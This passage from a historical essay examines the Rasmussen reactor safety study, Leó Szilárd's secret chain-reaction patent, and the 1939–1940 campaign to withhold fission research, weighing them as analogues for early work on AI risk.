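The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If there is also one chance in 200 that a careless mechanic disables both, the probability that cooling fails rises to about 0.006, more than five times as high. Analysts can easily overlook such a connection and greatly underestimate the risk.

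### One accident in 20,000 reactor-years

By adding up the paths that end in a melted core, Rasmussen's team arrived at about one such accident per 20,000 reactor-years. Sinick compared this with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted on 28 March 1979. He reckoned that American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. On the study's estimate, the chance of at least one such accident in that time was

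1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 per cent

Other sources put the total nearer 400 reactor-years, which gives 2 per cent. About 200 of those years had passed safely before the study came out, so the chance that an accident would contradict it so soon was even lower.

An accident that had a 2.5 per cent chance under Rasmussen's estimate is good reason to suspect the estimate, but does not refute it. If the true rate had been ten times as high, the chance would have been 22 per cent, about nine times as likely. The longer record fits his estimate better. American plants have now run for well over 4,000 reactor-years without a second meltdown, and his rate gives roughly a one in five chance of at least one meltdown in that time. This comparison somewhat overstates the study's accuracy, because plants became safer after 1979.

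Sinick suggested that if the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had the same cause as Three Mile Island, it might show that Three Mile Island was not a fluke. But the two accidents had different causes, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, on the study's own figures, such an accident "should have been expected" within 400 reactor-years. This seems to contradict the arithmetic above, but the commission was probably counting a broader kind of event. In the study, small leaks of cooling water, like the one that began the accident, were much more probable than meltdowns, because in most cases the emergency systems would prevent a meltdown.

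### The Lewis review and what the study anticipated

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, who reported in September 1978. They praised the use of fault trees and recommended that regulators use such methods more. They also found that the team had understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melting was too high or too low. Their harshest words, quoted in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), were for "indefensible" calculations and the "soothing tones" of the executive summary.

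In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned against uncritical use of the numbers. A senior official later recalled that this had a chilling effect on the staff. The Three Mile Island accident that March restored the study's reputation.

The accident began when pumps failed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, while a light on the control panel made the operators think the valve had closed. They also thought the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core overheated.

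Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as serious, and that operator error added significantly to the danger. The team had also expected the plant to contain most of the radioactivity after severe damage, and it did. The team had not foreseen that operators would misread the situation and turn down the pumps. The commission found that the NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed reactor designs.

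Others had come closer. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core could well have been uncovered. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do. According to the commission, the core at Three Mile Island would have survived if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, so a brief notice to operators might have prevented the accident. Such a notice would have been a highly targeted action with a large benefit, but it would have come less than two years before the accident, so it is not evidence about whether people can steer events decades away.

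### Why Sinick set the study aside

Sinick sent his assessment of Rasmussen less than an hour after his first email about Arrhenius. He thought the study had little relevance to MIRI's work because many people were already worried about reactors, the subject was narrow and technical, and the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few important ones. Muehlhauser, whose unpublished draft had praised the study, agreed not to pursue it further.

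When a study makes many predictions, it is easy to find a successful one afterwards. Rasmussen's study mentions tidal waves as a possible cause of an accident, and in 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Sinick rightly gave the study little credit for this, since a 21-volume report was likely to mention something resembling whatever happened next. The finding about small leaks deserves more credit, because Rasmussen's team ranked them above the large breaks that worried the regulators, and the next major accident supported that ranking.

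Sinick also wrote that experts had quickly found major flaws in the study and that it had become obsolete. This was true of its numbers, and he recognised that it had pioneered a method. But, as Bartel recounts, the method revived after 1979 and became a standard part of American reactor regulation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cautions that the method's success now looks more inevitable than it was.

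He was still right to leave the case out, for another reason, which he did not give. Rasmussen was estimating the risk from about 50 reactors that were already running, and he had records of how their parts had failed. Someone worried about a machine that nobody has built has no such records to put into a fault tree.

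## Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction, 1933–1936

Leó Szilárd had even less information than Rasmussen. In 1933 he began to think about a device that nobody had built, without knowing what materials it would require. He was a Hungarian physicist who had earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1922, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He left Germany in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler came to power, and that autumn he was in London with no job and no experience in nuclear physics.

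Szilárd got the idea from two things he had read. One was H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war that begins in 1956. Szilárd read it in 1932 and took it as fiction. The other was a newspaper report, in September 1933, of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. Szilárd (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was thinking this over when he stopped at a red light in London. As he crossed the street, he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He told the story decades later, and historians dispute the exact date. His memory of imagining an element "split by neutrons" may also owe something to hindsight, because nobody knew of fission, the splitting of a heavy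 nucleus into two large pieces, until the end of 1938.

### How the neutrons multiply

A neutron carries no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Even if each reaction releases two neutrons, though, the chain may not grow, because some neutrons always escape through the surface. What matters is k, the number of neutrons each reaction releases multiplied by the fraction of them that cause another reaction. After g rounds, N₀ neutrons have become

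N = N₀ × kᵍ

Suppose each reaction releases two neutrons and 60 of every 100 neutrons escape. The other 40 cause reactions that release 80, so k is 0.8 and the chain soon dies out. If only 40 escape, the other 60 cause reactions that release 120, so k is 1.2, and after 100 rounds the first 100 neutrons have become more than eight billion.

A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface relative to its volume. The critical mass is the mass of the smallest lump that can sustain the chain reaction. A tamper, a jacket of material that sends neutrons back into the lump, lowers the critical mass. If it returns 20 of the 60 neutrons that would have escaped, a lump that was too small can sustain the reaction.

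Szilárd worked out much of this in 1934, before anyone had seen such a reaction. Grace's report, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, finds the critical mass, the tamper and the potential for explosives in amendments he made to his patent application on 28 June and 4 July. He wrote of a critical thickness rather than a mass, and the Patent Office's examiner could not follow him. In April 1935 Bowstead (1935), a draughtsman who was preparing the papers, arranged for Szilárd to receive the examiner's queries. One of them asked how a very large number of particles could emerge from a sphere if, as Szilárd had written, their density at its surface was zero. (They can, because the density just inside is so high that particles stream outwards.)

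### What he got wrong

Szilárd had worked out what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, but he had not found one. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent line by line on his blog, Restricted Data, and found the details "kind of a confused mess". Szilárd was thinking of artificial radioactivity, a process Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie had just discovered, in which bombardment makes a stable atom radioactive. He hoped that a neutron might destabilize some nucleus enough for it to emit another neutron, or perhaps two.

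One of his examples used two elements in turn:

carbon-12 + dineutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + dineutron

A dineutron is two neutrons bound together. Each pair of steps uses up one dineutron and makes one, so the chain can continue but cannot grow. Wellerstein calculates that each pair of steps would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, whereas the fission of one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. The bigger problem is that dineutrons fall apart. In the final version of April 1935, Szilárd also relied on a particle made of four neutrons, and he insisted that a chain needed two different kinds of neutron, although fission chains need only ordinary ones.

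Szilárd also suggested a multiplying reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and gives off two. This reaction takes in 1.67 million electronvolts, so it could not have been a source of energy. The mistake was hardly his fault, since the published mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium look unstable. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error.

Szilárd came closest in his first application, of March 1934, which described chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium as the sort of element that might sustain them. Uranium was the right choice, but he picked it because it emits alpha particles, which does not show that it will release neutrons when struck by one. He also did not pursue it. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd wanted to start his search with iridium, some 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. This may be a mistake for indium, which Szilárd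 describes testing in 1938 and which is even further from uranium.

The passage on uranium is missing from the patent as the government eventually published it. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd removed it himself. Gene Dannen, a Szilárd researcher who argued with Wellerstein in the comments under his post, blames the examiner. Dannen once asked the British government for the official file, but the government could not find it.

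Wellerstein and Dannen also disagree about whether the patent describes a bomb. Dannen cites Szilárd's statement that if the thickness exceeded the critical value, "I can produce an explosion". Wellerstein replies that a growing chain reaction is not enough. The reactions must also release energy, and must do so before the heat blows the material apart, and Szilárd had no reason to expect either. He seems to have found one correct condition for a nuclear explosion but known of nothing that met it.

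### From the War Office to the Admiralty

Besides secrecy, Szilárd sought money to hire someone to test all 92 elements one after another, which he estimated would cost £2,000 (about $10,000 at the time). Patrick Blackett, a physicist at the University of London, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann listened sympathetically and tried to raise the sum, but failed.

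A British patent normally becomes public. An inventor could keep a patent on a weapon secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilárd needed a department that would take his. The War Office turned him down, then agreed to hear him in person, and on 27 September 1935 he explained his ideas to its Director of Radiological Research at Woolwich. In a letter of 8 October, Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, confirmed the refusal, as the War Office saw no reason to keep the specification secret.

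Szilárd tried the Admiralty next, with a supporting letter from Frederick Lindemann, who ran the Clarendon Laboratory at Oxford. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* identifies Lindemann as Szilárd's employer from 1935 to 1938 and as Winston Churchill's science adviser. Szilárd told the Admiralty that his process might lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and that foreign powers might use them. In February 1936 the Admiralty accepted. (AI Impacts credits the War Office in the body of its page and the Admiralty in a note. The note is right.)

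Szilárd also wanted a broader kind of secrecy. In 1935 he proposed to Lindemann that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the "dangerous zone" only among themselves (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). He expected people to think this premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, found scientific secrecy alien, and suspected that a man who patented his ideas was after money. The patent may therefore have made them less receptive to the proposal, although Szilárd gave the secret patent to the Admiralty for nothing. He revived the plan in 1939.

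### What the patent was for

In the popular story, Szilárd was hiding the bomb from Germany. Muehlhauser wrote in his draft that Szilárd filed the patent in a way that kept it secret from the Nazis, and the list of cases he and Sinick drew up in June 2013 describes it similarly. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, calls Szilárd's efforts the earliest case of nuclear arms control.

Wellerstein thinks Szilárd was using the secret patent to attract attention. Such patents were unusual, and requesting one required military and technical officials to examine the idea closely. Wellerstein believes Szilárd hoped they would be interested enough to pay for research, and did not think a patent would stop the Germans. He adds that Szilárd was less worried about Germany in 1934 than by 1939.

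According to Weart, Szilárd sought a patent because he wanted some control over how people used his work, and a patent was then the only way a scientist could get it.

Szilárd's letter to the Admiralty does not show whether he wanted the navy to fund his idea or only to keep it secret, because he had to present it as a weapon in either case. His actions after Woolwich are better evidence that he wanted secrecy. A military research department had already considered the idea and turned it down, but he kept looking for someone to keep the patent secret. He might have been hoping for a more receptive audience. But his letter to Lindemann, written at the time, is about restricting knowledge, and he later recalled that he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean and did not want the patent to become public.

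But the popular story doesn't explain why Szilárd filed a patent at all, since he could have hidden the idea by keeping quiet about it. Weart's reading seems the best of the three because it explains both the filing and the secrecy. It also leaves some truth in the popular version, since the countries Szilárd trusted would presumably not have included Germany.

Grace found the purpose unclear. According to MIRI's summary, she concluded that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. The document did stay secret until September 1949, but it contained little worth hiding. The discovery that made a bomb possible came from Berlin, and German scientists published it. Wellerstein doubts that the patent did much to interest the authorities, and the Admiralty's acceptance of it did not bring Szilárd the research money he wanted.

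After the war, Perrin, an official in the British Ministry of Supply's atomic energy division, told Szilárd that the patent seemed to depend on isotopes for which there was still no evidence (Perrin 1949). He wrote that it would be invalid in law and so was of no interest to the government. Neither he nor the American atomic energy authorities saw any reason to keep it secret.

### Whether his colleagues were right to doubt him

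Sinick dismissed the case in 2013 because he thought Szilárd's foresight was trivial. In the text he and Muehlhauser published, he argued it was obvious that anything releasing a huge amount of concentrated energy could serve as a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee from Hitler would not want the Nazis to have it. He would have been more impressed if Szilárd had kept the patent secret years before the Nazis took power. Muehlhauser agreed that they didn't need to investigate the case further.

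Wellerstein's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sinick's, that the idea was so speculative in 1934 that sensible people could take Szilárd for a crank. Both can be right because they are judging different steps. Foreseeing a bomb is easy once you accept that a chain reaction is possible. The hard part was believing in the chain reaction, and Szilárd was right about that when Rutherford disagreed. Sinick considered only the easy step, so his reason for dropping the case was poor.

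Wellerstein's argument about the hard step is that the necessary nuclear process had not been discovered, and he adds that no experiment supported Szilárd's guesses about what it might be. He accuses Szilárd's admirers of picking out the correct parts of the patent and ignoring the rest. Dannen has two good replies. First, Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that neutrons might exist in multiples, so the dineutron was a reasonable guess. Second, the physicists who doubted Szilárd had not read his patent applications, so the errors in them cannot have caused their doubts. Dannen thinks they believed that atomic energy was impossible, and quotes a remark attributed to the scientist Henry Tizard: "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?"

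Wellerstein is right that nobody in 1934 had good grounds for expecting the scheme to work, but that alone didn't justify refusing Szilárd the £2,000 he wanted to find out. At odds of 100 to 1 against, the search was worth funding if a positive answer was worth more than about £200,000, and cheap atomic power alone would have been worth far more. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist whom Weizmann consulted, thought the experiment should be done. But funders hear many long-shot proposals, and most come to nothing.

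Even success might not have made the world safer. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already splitting uranium in 1934 without realising it, and reported that it had made new, heavier elements. Dannen thinks Szilárd would have noticed the neutrons if he had repeated the experiment, because he was looking for them. In Dannen's view, he trusted Fermi and left uranium alone. Wellerstein is less confident, and considers Szilárd better at ideas than at experiments. If Szilárd had found fission in 1935 and his colleagues had refused to keep it secret, as they probably would have, Germany would have had four more years to work on a bomb.

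### What five years of thought gained him

After tests on indium failed, Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Within weeks Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton, told him of Otto Hahn's discovery that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilárd saw at once that the pieces would have too many neutrons and should shed some. On 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

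He also had the right equipment. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, had found that beryllium gives off slow neutrons when exposed to gamma rays from radium. Slow neutrons are ideal for testing uranium because any fast ones must come from fission. Szilárd sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium he had ordered earlier and borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University. Fermi, by then also at Columbia, had trouble with his own experiment until he borrowed Szilárd's source.

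Five years of thinking about the chain reaction had put Szilárd level with the leading physicists, or slightly ahead. Fermi had thought of it independently within weeks of hearing about fission, and a team in Paris published its own detection of the neutrons on 18 March. Szilárd was more clearly ahead on the question of what to do, because he had already decided that such results were dangerous and had a plan for withholding them. Almost none of this advantage came from the patent itself. Wellerstein's best argument for the patent is that it kept Szilárd interested in the subject.

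### The six characteristics

AI Impacts called the patent a "reasonably good example" of an effort like present work on AI risk, on roughly these grounds.

| Characteristic | AI Impacts' assessment of the patent |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Fairly novel |
| Low scientific concern | Other scientists mostly uninterested for at least five years |
| Complex prediction | Speculative physics, and a complicated path from it to weapons in a near-term war |
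| Specific solution | Secrecy has few other uses, but encouraging local research has more |
| Low feedback | Szilárd probably expected the danger to arrive abruptly, with little chance to learn |
| Early action | Unclear, but he quite plausibly expected the weapons at least fifteen years later |

The case's score for having a specific solution depends on Szilárd's purpose, which is disputed. If he wanted secrecy, the patent was useful only against the danger he foresaw, but if he wanted the military to fund nuclear research, that research might have been useful for medicine or power even if bombs had proved impossible.

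The score for low feedback looks too high. The characteristic concerns the response, and Szilárd learned quickly how his was going. The War Office refused him twice and the Admiralty accepted. He also tested his candidate elements one at a time and found that they did not work. But he could not learn whether secrecy would matter in the end.

There is little evidence either way on whether Szilárd was acting early. Wells set his atomic war in 1956, 22 years after Szilárd's first patent application, and Szilárd credited Wells with showing him what a chain reaction would mean. But Szilárd also said he had read the book as fiction, and he does not seem to have recorded a predicted date of his own.

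## The campaign to withhold fission research, 1939–1940

After the Munich crisis of September 1938, Szilárd was sure that war would come within a year. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb in time to use it, and he tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing on the subject. This was not early action as MIRI defined it, because he thought the danger was close. But MIRI reported that Grace found these efforts more successful than his patent. They failed in 1939 but largely succeeded in 1940.

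### Fermi's refusal and the letter to Joliot

Szilárd wanted to reach Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, the co-discoverer of artificial radioactivity. He thought they were the two people most likely to see that fission might start a chain reaction. But he got soaked in the rain and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had come up with the same idea and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington.

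Szilárd asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that this should be kept secret. In his memoirs, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd recalled that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilárd and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

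Szilárd thought that he and Fermi both meant to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that it would. Rabi had a good point, but he left out the drawback of withholding research, which was serious for Fermi because he believed that publication was basic to scientific morality.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that a chain reaction and extremely dangerous bombs might follow, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. But he did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. He said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send in a few weeks. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy.

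No cable came, so Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. They also had good reason to think Fermi would publish if they waited. On 18 March *Nature* printed their report that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing their papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day anyway. A few days later Fermi met Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, in Washington. Szilárd and Teller wanted to withhold the papers and Fermi did not, but after a long argument he agreed to abide by the majority and have the journal delay publication.

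When they heard about the French report, Fermi thought there was no longer anything to keep secret. Szilárd disagreed, because the French had not yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. He argued that if the Americans kept quiet, Joliot would have to withhold his results too, since they could read his and he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took several weeks to make it.

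### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A chain reaction sustains itself only if k, the number of neutrons each fission releases multiplied by the fraction that split another nucleus, is at least 1. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must split another nucleus. With 2.5 neutrons, about the true value, 40 per cent must, and with 3.5, only 29 per cent must.

The first French paper showed only that fission releases some neutrons. The Columbia group estimated that it releases about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The second French paper put the number between three and four (3.5, according to Wellerstein in his interview with Grace). This overestimate made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it was.

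### The proposed agreement

While Pegram deliberated, Szilárd and his friends tried to build an agreement. Szilárd and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, drafted a telegram to Halban, which Weisskopf signed because he and Halban were close friends. On 31 March they proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Szilárd had suggested much the same arrangement to Lindemann in 1935, without the provision for credit.

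Weisskopf also cabled Blackett, who had discouraged Szilárd a few years earlier. This time Blackett promised his support, as did John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States from Copenhagen, doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret. He still went along, and drafted a letter asking his institute to consult him before publishing on fission, though Weart thinks he did not post it at once. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The organisers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose support mattered because he saw nearly every important American physics paper.

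### Why Joliot refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutrons detected by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilárd replied that Roberts's finding was harmless. Roberts's neutrons came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilárd asked again whether the French would wait, and Joliot cabled that he thought they should publish now.

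The agency had also reported, wrongly, that the first French paper merely confirmed Roberts's result. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen this, in which case they had reason to feel that keeping quiet would cost them the credit. But the news reports were not their only reason. Looking back, the French team recalled several others:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
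- They did not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. As far as they knew, the only people behind it were two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
- They hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and thought it would be harder to raise money if someone else published first.
- They expected that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.
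- They thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

The last of these was reasonable given what people knew in April 1939, when they pictured a bomb as a mass of many tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nobody had seriously considered extracting a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most readily, and nobody had discovered plutonium. The French were mistaken about who supported the plan, but only because nobody they would have listened to had written to them. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the scheme more plausible. On the question of credit, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that Fermi and Joliot both wanted to publish their own discoveries and so had a conflict of interest (Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

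Weart's judgement that the campaign came "within an inch of success" seems generous, because a letter from Bohr would have answered only one of the French objections. The agreement was also weak at Columbia, where most of the physicists opposed secrecy. On a visit to the University of Illinois, Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. In fact Szilárd had told Goldhaber in confidence. According to Szilárd, Rabi's mistaken conclusion led Pegram to decide that Columbia should publish, and the papers appeared on 15 April.

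### What publication set off

The second French paper, which estimated the number of neutrons, appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace the German response. Within days Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, gave a talk about a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry held a conference on 29 April, where participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Abraham Esau, who led the conference, banned exports of uranium compounds. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office about the possibility of an explosive. By the time war broke out, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to nuclear fission.

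The same paper alarmed George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London. By 26 April a British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists, though Weart is less sure of that.

MIRI's summary of Grace's report attributes the start of several countries' nuclear weapons programmes to Joliot's publication. This overstates the publication's effect if "programmes" means projects to build a bomb. Joliot's paper prompted small research efforts, and the British one nearly ended after war began because the government's scientific advisers doubted that a bomb was possible.

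The timing leaves little doubt that the paper prompted the German letters, but it is much less clear how long Germany would have waited without it. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and newspapers had been discussing chain reactions since February. But detecting the neutrons took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and only the groups in Paris and New York were attempting it at the time. If the agreement had held until September, when France, Britain and Germany all stopped publishing, it might have delayed the German project by some months and would probably have delayed the British one too.

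Germany's opponents also learned from open publication. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in "an exceedingly violent explosion". This confirmed the fears of physicists in Britain, France and America. That same month Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on the critical mass, but went ahead because he thought a bomb would require separating a substantial amount of uranium-235, which seemed improbable. In the spring of 1940 he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, and they reported this secretly to the British government.

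### The second attempt

American journals were still printing fission research in early 1940. Roosevelt had appointed a committee on uranium the previous October, and Szilárd hoped it would take charge of secrecy. He also suggested to its chairman that young physicists who gave up publishing receive extra pay, because they had not yet made their names. The committee did little. At its April 1940 meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

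Szilárd had already begun withholding work in February, when he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work and asked Tate not to print it yet. Szilárd's memoirs show that this was also a threat, though Weart treats it only as self-restraint. Szilárd and Einstein arranged to let the government know that the paper would appear unless officials asked Szilárd to withhold it and took some action on uranium. In April Szilárd also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

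That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more easily. Graphite, which is almost pure carbon, is cheap and convenient, but it would be useless if it absorbed too many neutrons. Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbed very few. When Szilárd suggested they keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then took Szilárd's side, and Fermi gave in.

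In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper about uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. Turner proposed that when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns by steps into a new element, now called plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. A bomb-maker can separate plutonium from uranium chemically, but separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is extremely laborious because the two are chemically identical. Turner did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilárd replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that there was an official policy, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

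Two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had meanwhile made the element just before plutonium in this sequence. They did not see its connection to fission, and their report appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 June. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

### How journal review became government secrecy

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilárd and Wigner, had found a better way to withhold papers. He proposed that the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to review papers before publication. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. According to Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a subcommittee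 that included Wigner and Pegram and then told the editors its decision. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually be printed with its original date. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, though the government took no part and nobody was obliged to cooperate.

A year earlier, most of these people had thought secrecy futile or wrong. They changed their minds mainly because of the war. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months before. The plan was also better than the one Joliot had turned down. It came from a committee of the country's leading scientific body, protected researchers' credit for their discoveries, and needed agreement within only one country. Weart calls it an extraordinary coincidence that such a dangerous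 secret appeared just as such a major war began. The role of the war limits what the case can teach about other technologies.

The review kept important results out of print. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the discovery of plutonium but voluntarily held them back until after the war. TIME reported that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because so little open research was left.

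Wellerstein described to Grace how this voluntary system gradually turned into state secrecy by 1943. Individuals censored themselves at first, and then journals took over the censorship. Civilian research agencies took control as the government began to fund the work, followed by the army when it took charge of building the bomb. The physicists had expected the restrictions to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of them would end soon after the war. Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to lasting institutions. Szilárd is unlikely to have wanted all of these effects, since he later argued strongly for open publication.

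### The graphite story

The best-known argument that secrecy slowed Germany concerns Fermi's graphite measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. German physicists turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never built a working reactor. Weart argued in 1976 that if Fermi had published his measurement, the Germans might have discovered their mistake and the war might conceivably have gone differently. Ord repeated the story of the error in 2022 and added that the Germans never discovered it.

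Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), later published in the *European Physical Journal H* (2025). They went back to the wartime reports and repeated Bothe's calculation with modern data.

Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as an area, called the absorption cross section. For carbon the convenient unit is the millibarn, or 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. Bothe packed graphite bricks into a sphere, put a neutron source inside, and measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far slow neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. He then used the formula

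σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross section, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. His diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this was due to impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7. He attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8, and Bothe's had a margin of error of 1.

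Bothe mistakenly used too low a value for σₛ, which made the absorption look about a fifth too high, but Fermi used almost the same value. Bothe also missed the boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so about five boron atoms per million double the graphite's absorption. Much of the boron escapes as a gas when graphite burns, so it did not show up in the ash. Fermi ran the same kind of test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the result. Szilárd guessed that boron had evaporated, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had analysed the graphite for him, thought the loss would be small and saw no point in investigating.

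Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) | Impurities as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer graphite | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
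| American AGOT graphite | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | – |

Bothe's conclusion was therefore right for the graphite he had, though wrong for carbon itself. Fermi's test with the Speer graphite in May 1942 gave a k of 0.995, just short of 1, and he needed the even purer AGOT graphite for the first reactor that December. Both graphites were made from a Pennsylvania oil company's coke, which happened to contain very little boron. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, was short of coke for steelmaking, and had no known way to remove boron from graphite. Ordinary heating did not work, and the chlorine process that does was not invented until 1947.

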